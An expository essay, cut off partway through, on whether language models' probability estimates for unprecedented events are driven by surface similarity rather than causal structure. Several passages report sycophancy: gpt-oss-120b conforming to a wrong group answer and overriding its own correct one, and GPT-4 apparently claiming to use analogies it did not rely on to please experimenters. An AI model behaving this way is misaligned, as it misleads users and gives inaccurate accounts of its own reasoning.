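# Are Language Models' Probability Estimates for Unprecedented Events Driven by Surface Similarity?

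## What it would mean for an estimate to rest on surface similarity

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it. People now ask them how likely a recession, a flood or a war is. Some of these questions concern events that have happened many times, so a good answer can use the record. Others concern events that have never happened, and with no frequency to look up, it is hard to know what the model's estimate is based on. It may reflect the causes that would bring the event about, or little more than a resemblance between the question and some other text, either in the prompt (the text the user supplies) or in the writing on which developers trained the model.

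For example, no cyberattack has ever blacked out the whole of the continental United States. Suppose someone asks a model about this in two separate conversations, with these prompts:

> What is the probability that, before the end of 2030, a cyberattack will cut off electricity to the entire continental United States for at least 24 hours?

> The power went out on my street last night because a squirrel got into the transformer. What is the probability that, before the end of 2030, a cyberattack will cut off electricity to the entire continental United States for at least 24 hours?

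Suppose also that the model answers 1% to the first and 4% to the second (these figures are invented). The difference is a mistake, or at least needs explaining. An attacker would have to bring down all three of the largely separate grids that serve the continental United States, and a squirrel in one transformer is not evidence about whether anyone can do that.

The squirrel sentence has *surface similarity* to the question, meaning a resemblance in words, topic, names or setting that has no bearing on what causes the outcome. It is also *irrelevant context*, which is material in the prompt that should not change a well-reasoned estimate. Irrelevant context need not resemble the question; a remark about the weather would also qualify. Suppose the prompt instead opened with a sentence about a tainted software update that shut down the booking systems of several hundred hospitals in one afternoon.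 That sentence has *structural similarity* to the question, a resemblance in the causal relations that produce the outcome, even though it doesn't mention electricity. Many separately run organisations failed together because they depended on one supplier's code. A forecaster who had not known that this could happen should probably raise the estimate. An estimate therefore rests on surface similarity to the extent that the squirrel sentence changes it, while any change due to the hospital sentence reflects reliance on causes.

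Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran an experiment similar to the squirrel one, using stock prices. They gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b sixty days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that a coming day's return would fall in a certain range. In some runs, they put a note from the requester between the data and the question. The requester mentioned having had coffee that morning in one note, wrote "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" in another, and in a third claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70%. Most of the notes made the model's answers significantly less consistent with one another, in the worst cases by roughly a factor of ten. Stock returns have plenty of precedent, so the result does not settle anything about blackouts, but it does show that stray remarks can disturb a forecast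 even when the model has good data.

### How a model produces a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The program turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. It then picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and starts again.

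The simplest way to get a forecast out of such a system is to ask for a number and read the number it writes. This is a *stated probability*. Andrews and Sarkar did it this way, requesting a single value between 0 and 1 to four decimal places. But the written number is itself a pick from a distribution. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to express confidence, starts from exactly this fact: when a model writes "Confidence: 80%", the 80 has beaten a hundred other candidates from 0 to 100, each with a probability of its own. If the model writes one digit at a time, then each digit has its own set of alternatives, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging over them. Say the model writes "15". Its probabilities for the first digit were 0.6 for a 1, 0.3 for a 0 and 0.1 for a 2, and for the second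 digit 0.8 for a 5 and 0.2 for a 0. The average first digit is 0.8, worth 8 points, and the average second digit is 4, so the distribution behind the written 15% centres on 12%. (The method treats the two digits as independent, which is only an approximation.)

The other way is to have the model answer "Yes" or "No" and read off the probability it assigned to the token "Yes". This *token probability* measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, which depends on the preceding text as much as on the facts, so we shouldn't assume it shows the model's real belief more directly than a stated probability does. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average token probability of the answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for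 a guess and a probability. Stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt.

The two readings disagree. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token-based confidence on the same questions, all of which had known answers. The worst failures came when the token probabilities were spread over many options but the model still stated high confidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compared both readings on real forecasting questions from the website Metaculus and found neither clearly better. Both matched the human forecasters poorly. The models tested had at most eight billion parameters, though, far fewer than the systems people now consult.

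A model can also write out its reasoning before it gives a number. The number then depends on that reasoning too, so the squirrel can affect it in two ways: the reasoning may bring it up as if it mattered, or the number may shift with no mention of it. The way the number is requested also affects the answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) asked models, some of them recent, how likely everyday statements were. Single direct answers clustered at the ends of the scale. Asking instead for five candidate estimates with a weight on each, and taking the weighted average, reduced the share of extreme answers in all 15 model set-ups, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. In a smaller trial on two OpenAI models, reasoning first also reduced the share of extreme answers, from 13% and 18% to 9% and 11%. The question stayed the same in all these comparisons, so a shift of three points between two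 prompts means something only if the researcher asked for the number in the same way both times.

### Degrees of novelty

An *unprecedented event* is an event of a kind that has not occurred before, so there is no direct frequency of past occurrences. This depends on how narrowly the kind is defined, and under a narrow enough definition every event is unprecedented. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, in *Probability and Uncertainty in Economic Modeling*, imagine a school-leaver, Bob, who is thinking of joining the army and wants to know the probability of a war in the next few years. Bob could take a *reference class*, a set of past cases that count as comparable, and compute the *base rate*, the share of those cases that ended in war. But a class of every recorded conflict mixes cases that have little to do with each other, and a class of only conflicts identical to the present one is empty.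 A natural solution is to count all past cases and weight each by its similarity to the present one, though the estimate then depends on which sort of similarity determines the weights.

So novelty comes in degrees. The least novel events are new instances of a familiar kind. Next winter's storms will cut power somewhere, and although no storm exactly repeats an earlier one, utilities have decades of records. The blackout question combines familiar parts in a new way. Hackers have cut power to parts of Ukraine, and whole countries have lost power for other reasons, but hackers have never caused a blackout on that scale. The most novel events are of a new kind, such as the arrival of a message from another civilisation, and even their parts have no precedent.

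Paté-Cornell (2012), *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, similarly distinguishes perfect storms, which are mainly a matter of chance because known things coincide, from black swans, which are mainly a matter of ignorance. Past statistics can be inadequate for both, because the sample is too small or the system has changed since the data were collected. But a forecaster can still estimate the probability of a new combination from its parts. For example, a forecaster might put the chance that attackers bring down one American grid for a day by 2030 at 10%, the chance that the same attack then brings down a second at 30%, and the chance that it then brings down a third at 40%. The product is 1.2%. If the forecaster had treated the grids as unconnected targets, each at 10%, the answer would have been 0.1%. In this made-up example, whether the grids share a weakness changes the estimate twelvefold,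 so the argument should be about that. A new kind of event may have no such parts to multiply, and forecasters may have to rely mostly on resemblance.

Readers cannot tell any of this from the final number. Gilboa and his co-authors describe an admissions officer who gives each of two applicants a 60% chance of success. For one applicant, the officer relies on long experience with students from the same college. The other comes from a country the officer knows nothing about, so the officer uses the overall average. Forecasting prompts can push models to answer in the second way. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses a prompt that requires a probability "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" and includes an instruction to pick the base rate if the model cannot answer. An unprecedented event has no direct base rate, so the model has to get its number from something else.

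### Scoring a forecast, with and without an outcome

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a model gives 10% on each of fifty questions and five of the events happen, it is well calibrated at that level. If fifteen happen, its estimates should have been 30%. Measuring calibration requires many outcomes, and a single blackout question has only one, which won't be known until the end of 2030.

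The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such rules reward calibration and discourage unjustified confidence. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

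But the score doesn't help much in comparing the two blackout answers. If no blackout happens, the 1% answer scores 0.0001 and the 4% answer scores 0.0016, a difference of only 0.0015 even though one forecast is four times the other. If the blackout does happen, they score 0.9801 and 0.9216, which are both terrible. An estimate for a rare event can therefore be several times too high for years without a noticeable penalty.

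*Coherence* is the agreement of a set of stated probabilities with the laws of probability, and it is the only one of the three that can be checked without knowing the outcome. Suppose the model gives 4% to the blackout and, in another conversation, 90% to there being no such blackout. One of the two must be true, so the figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 94%. Someone who could buy a one-dollar bet on each side at those prices would pay 94 cents and collect a dollar whatever happened. (Betting theorists call such a guaranteed profit a Dutch book, hence Andrews and Sarkar's title.) If the squirrel really is irrelevant, the original answers of 1% and 4% are also incoherent, because a trader could buy the same bet at the lower price and sell it at the higher. Coherent estimates can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share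 will rise by precisely 150% is perfectly coherent.

### Four explanations of a shift

The surface-similarity explanation for the rise from 1% to 4% is a *bias towards what resembles the question*. The squirrel sentence makes text about power cuts more probable, and the estimate rises with it. There is good evidence for this tendency in next-word prediction. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to pairs of sentences, such as a car getting a parking ticket from an explorer (odd but possible) and from a brake (impossible, but related to cars). When the impossible word was related to the context and the possible one was not, every model tested did no better than chance at favouring the possible sentence, and many did worse. In a family of models running from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, neither size nor further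 training helped. However, these were base models, without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the probability of a sentence differs from a model's answer when asked how probable an event is. The experiment makes the bias plausible in stated forecasts but doesn't show that it occurs there.

Another possibility is *reasonable use of a cue when nothing better is available*. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, showed gpt-oss-120b an *anchor*, a number that comes before an estimate and may pull the estimate towards it. The anchor typically had no effect on general-knowledge questions, but the model more or less copied it when estimating invented quantities, which it could not know anything about. As Bose notes, the anchor was the only information in the prompt, so copying it may have been sensible, even though it looks like extreme bias. Unprecedented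 events fall between these two cases, since a model may know a great deal about power grids and still have no frequency for the event. Bose had not yet tested questions where the model has such partial knowledge.

Still, this defence can't excuse every change in an estimate. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of an event by the probability of the evidence if the event is coming, divided by its probability if the event is not. Raising an estimate from 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to 4% (1 to 24) requires a ratio of about four. The user would have to be four times as likely to mention a squirrel if a national blackout were coming than if it were not, which is absurd. A gut feeling of 70% is a harder case, because even an uninformed person's hunch might carry a little information. People also usually mention things for a reason, and a model that has learned this from human conversation will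 tend to look for one.

An estimate can also shift through *compliance with what the user seems to want*, even when the model's grasp of the facts is intact. Someone who brings up a power cut may sound worried, and the model may give a higher number to agree with them. In Bose's experiments, a group of scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer to an easy question about the lengths of lines. When the prompt didn't mention psychology, gpt-oss-120b never went along with them. When the prompt described the study as a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, it went along 83% of the time, sometimes writing down the correct answer and then overriding it. Two of Meta's Llama models went along at or near 0% of the time with either prompt.

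*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) finds that, on multiple-choice questions, a user's suggestion shifts the model's logits by about the same amount however certain the model was beforehand. Whether the answer flips depends mostly on how strongly the model favored its original answer. If stated probabilities behave similarly, which is uncertain, the same logit shift that raises 1% to 4% would raise 50% to about 80%. A small change in a very low estimate could therefore reflect a fairly strong effect of the user's suggestion.

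The simplest explanation for a shift in the estimate is *random variation*. Programs that run language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can give 1% on one run and 4% on the next. The amount a model's answer varies when the same question is repeated is its *noise floor*, and other explanations are worth considering only if the shift is larger than that. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiments the noise floor was low: 95% of gpt-oss-120b's answers were the same in all five passes, and averaging the passes made the forecasts only modestly more coherent. But this was one model, given sixty days of data. Answers may be less consistent on a question with no data, so anyone comparing the two blackout prompts would need to run each of them many times.

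## How past cases become a probability

Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, turned the idea of weighting past cases by similarity into a formula. For a yes-or-no question, give each past case *i* an outcome *y(i)*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a weight *s(i)* for its similarity to the present case. Then:

> P = (sum of *s(i)* × *y(i)*) ÷ (sum of *s(i)*)

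If every past case has the same weight, P is the frequency of the event among all of them. If only cases identical to the present one have weight, P is the frequency among those. Other weights give a value in between.

Suppose hackers have broken into an electricity company that runs four regional grids, each from its own control room. A forecaster wants the probability that they will black out all four, and knows of three earlier break-ins (all invented):

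| Past case | Did the whole system fail? | Surface weight | Structural weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island electricity company with one control room | Yes (1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Port operator with five separately run terminals | No (0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Railway with six separately run regions | No (0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Estimate** | | **80%** | **20%** |

The surface weights are higher for the island because it also involves hackers and electricity. The structural weights are higher for the port and the railway because a failure there would have had to cross from one separately run part to another, as it would in the four grids. With the same cases and arithmetic, one set of weights gives a probability four times higher than the other.

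The formula also shows why a little weight can change a low estimate so much. If a new case in which the event happened takes a share *f* of the total weight, an estimate of P rises to P + *f*(1 − P). The squirrel in the transformer would need only about 3% of the weight to raise the blackout estimate from 1% to 4%, provided the model counted it as a case in which the power went out. The same 3% would raise an estimate of 50% to only 51.5%.

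### What the formula assumes

Billot and colleagues derived the weighted average from two conditions. *Invariance* means that the order of the cases doesn't affect the estimate. If recent cases should count for more, each case's description can include its date. *Concatenation* means that the estimate from two sets of cases combined lies between the estimates from each set alone. So if a company would shut down its network based on either set alone, it would also do so based on both together.

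These conditions are equivalent to taking a weighted average of the probabilities that the individual cases suggest, provided there are at least three possible outcomes and the forecaster's beliefs vary enough from one set of cases to another. Wang (2019), a comment also titled *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, extended the proof to situations where several cases suggest the same probabilities. With only two outcomes, concatenation does not single out the weighted average, because the square of the weighted average also satisfies it. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler dealt with yes-or-no questions separately.

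Two further assumptions produce the simple version above, in which each case contributes a 1 or 0. The first is that relabelling the outcomes changes nothing else, so a case's weight can't depend on how it turned out. The second is that an outcome nobody has observed gets a probability of zero, which is a problem for unprecedented events. Taken literally, the formula gives 0% to a blackout of the continental United States. Billot and colleagues intend the formula for large records, where they think zero may be acceptable. With a single past case, it gives a probability of 100% to whatever happened in that case. A forecaster who wants a probability other than zero for an unprecedented event has to use events of a different kind as substitutes.

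Concatenation can also fail when forecasters reason from the cases instead of only averaging them. Billot and colleagues give the example of someone who estimates a coin's bias from past tosses and uses it to predict several future ones. The same thing can happen with blackouts. One file might cover ten grids that hackers always managed to enter, but where faults never spread. A second might cover ten grids that hackers never managed to enter, but where faults always spread. On either file alone, the chance of a break-in that spreads is zero. Across both files, hackers got in half the time and faults spread half the time, so if the two are independent, the chance of a break-in that spreads is 25%.

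The formula cannot produce the 25% estimate, because any weighted average of two zeros is zero. Yet the reasoning behind that estimate is a sensible way to judge the probability of a new combination, and it is the same kind of reasoning as multiplying the chances for the three American grids. The formula is therefore best read as a model of judging by resemblance. Good structural weights improve that judgement, but a forecaster who understands the causes can reach estimates that no choice of weights would produce.

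The formula doesn't supply the weights either. Billot and colleagues think the similarity function should be chosen using past data. A doctor with thousands of patients can check whether age or heart condition better predicts a treatment's outcome. An event that has never happened has no outcomes to check against, so the weights have to come from somewhere else.

### Where people get their weights

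*Judgment under Uncertainty*, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes how people tend to rate an event as probable when it resembles a class, and therefore neglect base rates. Knowing what kind of resemblance is involved helps identify when this tendency leads to error.

Psychologist Dedre Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory separates the attributes of things from the relations between them. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) illustrates the theory with the solar system and the atom. A planet and an electron share few attributes, but the planet orbits the sun as the electron orbits the nucleus. Gentner calls a pair like this, with many shared relations but few shared attributes, an *analogy*. A pair that shares many attributes but few relations is a *mere appearance match*, and a pair that shares many of both has *literal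 similarity*. All of these are matters of degree. The island electricity company is close to a mere appearance match for the four grids, while the port is an analogy.

The theory also gives priority to higher-order relations, which are relations between other relations. For example, the hackers stopped only one of the port's terminals because the terminals had separate controls. The causal link between those two facts is a higher-order relation, and it is the part worth carrying over to the grids.

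To use an analogy, a person retrieves a past case from memory and then maps its parts onto the new situation. According to Petersen and colleagues, people prefer relational matches when they have the cases in front of them, but surface similarity affects which cases they retrieve. A forecaster can therefore weigh the remembered cases sensibly and still be badly wrong. If the port and the railway never come to mind, they get a weight of zero, and the forecaster bases the estimate on the island alone.

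President Lyndon Johnson invoked the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler as a reason not to conciliate in Vietnam. Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981) tested whether such comparisons influence people even when the resemblance is irrelevant. In two of its three experiments, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented college players, and gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. In the third, 42 political science students advised on an invented international crisis, and irrelevant similarities to historical events influenced their recommendations. The groups were small and the participants gave ratings and advice, not probabilities, but the coaches and sportswriters were judging something they knew well.

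### Recalling one thing to imagine another

Economists have since measured the effect on probabilities. Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining the Future*, propose that people estimate a new risk by recalling experiences and using them to imagine it. The chance of recalling an experience *e* is proportional to its similarity to the event, S(*e*). Once recalled, it lets the person imagine the event with probability σ(*e*), which also rises with similarity. The estimate from memory is:

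> (sum of S(*e*) × σ(*e*)) ÷ (sum of S(*e*))

This has the same shape as the formula of Billot and colleagues, with σ(*e*) in place of the recorded outcome. The substitution removes the problem of the automatic zero, because an experience can help someone imagine an event without being an instance of it. It also lets similarity count twice, in what people recall and in what they make of it. (In the full model, people sometimes report a statistic they have heard instead of relying on memory.)

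Experiences also compete, because each one adds to the denominator. A new experience raises the estimate only if its σ(*e*) is above the current average. If someone's memories currently average 5%, recalling one with a σ(*e*) of 2% lowers the estimate and may also crowd out a more relevant memory. Bordalo and colleagues contrast this with case-based models, in which relevant data can be unrepresentative but people don't fail to recall it.

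The model was developed to explain surveys of 4,525 Americans during 2020, before Covid vaccines existed. The surveys asked how many of 1,000 infected people would die. The median answer was equivalent to 3.3% and the mean to 8.6%, while scientific estimates at the time were about 0.68%. Respondents who had been in hospital in the past year for something other than Covid averaged 11.8%, compared with 7.9% for everyone else. People who had been through hardships unrelated to health, such as poverty or military service, tended to give lower estimates.

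This might explain why younger people rated their own risk of dying if infected higher than older people did. People aged 18 to 30 put it at 8% on average and people over 68 put it at 3.6%, while the actual figures were about 0.01% and 4.7%. On the memory account, older people have more unrelated hardships to recall, and these crowd out the memories that would make a Covid death easy to imagine. But these findings are correlations. People recently in hospital differ from others in many ways, and a few of their stays may have been for respiratory illness, which is arguably relevant.

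A later experiment by the same researchers avoids most of this difficulty. In May 2023, 3,000 people estimated the chance that a major cyberattack on American infrastructure would significantly affect them within five years. Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned them to recall the theft of their identity or data, financial trouble, the death of a loved one, or nothing. The reminders gave no new information, since people already knew what had happened to them.

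Among participants who had had each experience, recalling identity theft raised estimates by 0.22 standard deviations, recalling financial trouble by 0.12, and recalling a death by 0.10, though the last effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants also rated how similar each experience was to a cyberattack on a scale from 1 to 7, and the averages followed the same order, with 5.95 for identity theft, 3.22 for financial trouble and 1.95 for a death. Among bereaved participants, recalling the death raised estimates by 0.22 standard deviations for those who saw a relatively strong resemblance to a cyberattack, and hardly at all for those who saw less.

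The ratings may be unreliable because people gave them at the end of the survey, when someone who had just given a high estimate might have seen more resemblance. The evidence that memories crowd each other out was weak in the full sample. It was clear only in the half who gave higher answers to an unrelated question about snowfall, which the researchers used as a sign of reliance on experience. The basic result comes from random assignment, so it doesn't depend on either point.

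Similar reminders also change people's forecasts of things they have lived with for years, such as inflation and house prices. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026) tested this on more than 4,000 Dutch households in *The Psychology of Macroeconomic Expectations*. Recalling a personal financial or health problem raised the average inflation forecast by 1.01 percentage points, compared with an average of 5.46%, and the forecast of house price growth by 1.08 points, compared with 6.51%. Financial problems had the larger effect. The reminders also raised people's estimates of past inflation, which suggests that they changed which facts came to mind as well as people's mood.

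*Investor memory and biased beliefs* combines a survey of investors with their transaction records and finds that a rising market leads them to remember their past experiences more positively. Their remembered experiences explained their beliefs better than their actual experiences did.

### Can a language model tell a good analogy from a bad one?

A language model can draw past cases from its prompt and from what it absorbed in training. In *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4, now several generations old, could match a problem with the right precedent when a wrong one was also available.

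They used two stories. In one, a cancer doctor aims several weak beams of radiation at a tumour from different angles, so that only the tumour receives the full dose. In the other, dolphins push shipwrecked sailors in all directions, but only the sailors who happen to reach land come home, and they credit the dolphins with pushing them there.

Each story fits one of two business problems. In the first, a coastal factory needs more supplies than either the roads or the railway can carry, so it could split the load between them, as the doctor split the beam. In the second, participants who completed a voluntary training programme reported a 23% rise in productivity, but productivity fell by 8% when the company made the programme compulsory. As with the sailors, the good reports came only from those who made it to the end. The dolphin story and the factory problem both involve the sea, and this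 superficial similarity could suggest the wrong match.

The study compared 199 business students with 60 GPT-4 trials, 15 for each problem with a hint and 15 without. The students and GPT-4 read and summarised both stories before attempting one of the problems. They then received a hint that one of the stories might help, and tried again. GPT-4 was much better at solving the problems. It solved the factory problem in one of 15 trials before the hint and all 15 after it, and the training problem in 14 before and all 15 after. The students' success rates after the hint were 8.7% on the factory problem and 37% on the training problem.

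Naming the story behind the solution was another matter. Puranam and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of claimed matches that were right, and *recall*, the share of right matches that the student or model claimed. Accuracy counts correct rejections too. After the hint, the results were:

| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, radiation story | 52% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-4, dolphin story | 50% | 100% | 50% |
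| Students, radiation story | 67% | 26% | 57% |
| Students, dolphin story | 75% | 39% | 63% |

GPT-4's perfect recall is weak evidence that it could tell the stories apart. It claimed to have used the dolphin story in all 30 trials and the radiation story in 29. Each story fitted exactly half the trials, so a model that couldn't tell them apart would score 100% recall and 50% precision by naming both every time. Before the hint, GPT-4 never named either story. Puranam and colleagues suggest that the model was giving the experimenters what they seemed to want, which is the compliance explanation again.

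Most of GPT-4's mistaken analogies rested on surface similarity, while the students more often applied the wrong causal pattern. In one trial, for example, GPT-4 drew on the dolphins to propose that the factory look into underwater drones for moving goods.

Other examples are less clear. GPT-4 compared the compulsory training to radiation that harms healthy tissue, since a programme for everyone might not suit everyone, and the researchers classed this as a surface error. A student argued that the training, like a strong beam, had helped some people and damaged those around them. The researchers classed this as a structural error, although the two arguments are nearly the same. The contrast between the model and the students therefore depends partly on how the researchers separated surface errors from structural ones, but the table of matches does not depend on that distinction.

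### What newer models can do

More recent models do much better on a related task. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) gave models a short story and asked them to rate how closely each of 20 others paralleled it. The true parallels illustrated the same proverb as the first story, often with different characters and settings, while some of the false ones resembled it on the surface. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, scored about 0.82 on a measure that reaches 1 when every true parallel ranks above every false one. In pairwise comparisons, they ranked the true parallel above the false one about 89% of the time. Two small Llama 3 models from Meta, with one and eight billion parameters, scored about 0.35 and did no better than chance in the pairwise comparisons.

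So it would be wrong to conclude from GPT-4's results that language models in general can recognize only surface similarities. But McGovern and colleagues told the models to look for parallels, whereas someone asking for the probability of a blackout does not.

A model might also represent a parallel internally but fail to use it. Researchers look for this with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train on a model's internal activity to find out what information is there. McGovern and colleagues used probes on the Llama models for a different task, finding phrases that mirror each other in Augustine's sermons. The probes scored 0.93, but the models scored less than 0.18 when asked, so the models appear to have a lot of knowledge that they don't use.

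The probes may simply have been detecting position, however. Mirrored phrases in a sermon tend to be close together, and a method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, higher than the probes. McGovern and colleagues shuffled the phrases when they questioned the models directly, which removed that clue. On the proverb stories, where position doesn't help, probes and direct questions both scored about 0.35, so there was no sign of hidden knowledge about the kind of analogy that matters most for forecasting.

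Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, have better evidence, because they changed the models' internal activity as well as measuring it. They used analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", and kept only those where the model knew both authors and couldn't guess the answer without the first pair. Any failure therefore had to do with the analogy itself. In the open model Qwen2.5-14B, the attributes of the people and books were present in the internal activity whether or not the model answered correctly, but the relation ("author of") was present much less often when the model failed. This is close to Gentner's distinction between attributes and relations.

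But a missing relation didn't explain every failure. Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair in failed analogies with a pair from an analogy that the model had solved, which changed the model's response in at most 38.4% of cases. For the remaining failures, they copied internal activity from one position in the sentence to another, to help move the relation to where the model would use it. This corrected up to 38.1% of them. In those cases, the model apparently had the relation but didn't apply it. People, by contrast, usually apply a relation fairly easily once they have found it.

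Lee and colleagues found something similar with stories. They made models choose between a story that was a true parallel to another and a decoy with similar nouns, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the parallel with the options in both orders. When models succeeded, their internal activity matched the corresponding parts of the two parallel stories more closely, even though the stories shared few words. All the models in these experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for the systems people now consult.

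### From an analogy to a forecast

These experiments concern the weights in the weighted average. They show that GPT-4 named precedents almost indiscriminately after a hint, that small models often lose or fail to apply the relation that makes an analogy work, and that the best models of late 2025 could usually rank parallels correctly when asked to. In none of the three studies were models asked for the probability of an event, so it is an inference that a poor analogy changes a model's forecast, though similar effects in people support it.

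The inference could fail because the analogies a model mentions may not be the ones that affect its answer. GPT-4 solved the training problem in 14 of 15 trials before it had named any story. It may have used the dolphin story without saying so, or it may have known about this kind of bias from its training and not needed the story. Likewise, whether a forecast mentions the island blackout may not show how much that case affected the probability. Testing this requires varying surface and structural similarity independently and measuring how the probability changes.

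A model could be very good at ranking stories by analogy and still give poor estimates of rare events. A 1% estimate quadruples if only 3% of the weight goes to a wrong case in which the event happened. A model that ranks one pair in nine wrong doesn't necessarily misplace a ninth of the weight, and there is no known way to convert one error rate into the other.

The choice of a reference class brings similarity into a forecast more openly. It amounts to giving a weight of 1 to every case in the class and 0 to every other case. Return to the company with four regional grids, and suppose the forecaster now has an archive of 200 break-ins (again invented):

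| Reference class | Break-ins | Whole system failed | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Electricity companies | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Organisations with separately run parts | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Electricity companies with separately run parts | 1 | 0 | 0% |

If what matters is whether a failure can spread from one control room to another, 5% is the better starting point. Most people would probably start from the electricity companies' 30%, because the question is about electricity. But if most of those companies had a single control room, their rate reflects a weakness that this company doesn't have. The 5% would be the wrong starting point if all four control rooms ran the same vulnerable software, because the same attack could then work on all of them. The forecaster can't choose between the two rates from the archive alone and has to know how the attack works.

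Narrowing the class until it fits perfectly doesn't help, because it leaves only one break-in. The weighted average would let the forecaster keep the imperfect matches but count them less. If the forecaster counts the 40 organisations with separately run parts in full and the other 49 electricity companies at one fifth, the estimate is 10%. But choosing one fifth is itself a judgement of similarity, and a forecaster thinking mainly about electricity would have chosen a larger fraction.

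This mistake could be hard to spot in a language model's written reasoning. The model might state that 30% of break-ins at electricity companies brought down the whole system, adjust the figure a little and answer 25%. Both the frequency and the arithmetic would be correct. Instructing the model to start from a base rate would not prevent the error, because it already starts from one.

No reference class contains a blackout of the continental United States, so the forecaster must also decide which smaller failures count as a yes. Counting the island's blackout would mean assuming that whatever let hackers black out a place with one control room could also let them black out a continent with three largely separate grids.

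## Irrelevant numbers in the prompt

A number can shift an estimate even when it has nothing to do with the question, unlike a badly chosen precedent, which at least describes a similar event. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped on 10 for one group of participants and on 65 for another. The participants then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65.

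The *anchoring index* measures how strong the effect is:

> anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, this is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, 1 means people in effect copied it, and a negative index means their estimates moved the opposite way. Bose puts the typical human index at about 0.49, while Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, give a usual human range of 0.4 to 0.6.

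The index is also a weight, much like the weights on past cases. Suppose someone would have answered *m* without an anchor, and gives the anchor *A* a share *w* of the total weight. The answer is then (1 − *w*) × *m* + *w* × *A*. Subtracting the low-anchor answer from the high-anchor answer cancels *m* and leaves *w* times the gap between the anchors, so the index equals *w*. On this reading, the wheel's number received about a third of the weight in each answer, as if it were another past case, even though it described no past event.

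Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, repeated the United Nations experiment on six small and now old language models. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo computed the model's probability of giving each answer from 0% to 100%, then averaged the answers, weighted by those probabilities. The original experiment is famous enough to appear in training data, so most of the questions were about other groups of countries, and some used other pairs of anchors. The average answer was usually higher with the higher anchor, but the size of the difference varied greatly between models.

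### How experimenters present the number

Tversky and Kahneman asked their participants to compare the anchor with the true value. Huang and colleagues did the same in one set of questions, asking models whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords before asking how many it has. In another set, they only mentioned a number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", before asking what a pelican weighs. A model could reasonably treat 2,500 as a hint, since someone who asks about that number might well think it is plausible. Moving an estimate of a pelican's weight toward 114 would be a mistake, because the slot machine's result is unrelated to it.

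Other details of the design can reverse the result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, varying the model, the system prompt, the anchor's distance and presentation, the questions and the treatment of outliers. The anchoring indices ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies, reported human-like anchoring in all of them, and left out the many versions with opposite results. An index from a single design is therefore weak evidence. A result deserves more trust if it recurs in a different design, or if the researcher fixed the design before seeing any data.

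### Known facts and invented quantities

The clearest pattern so far concerns what the model already knows. Bose tested gpt-oss-120b on general knowledge and on invented quantities, using six versions of the prompt for each and scoring 150 to 160 answers per version. The prompt either mentioned a study of anchoring or did not, and it described the model as agreeable, disagreeable or neither.

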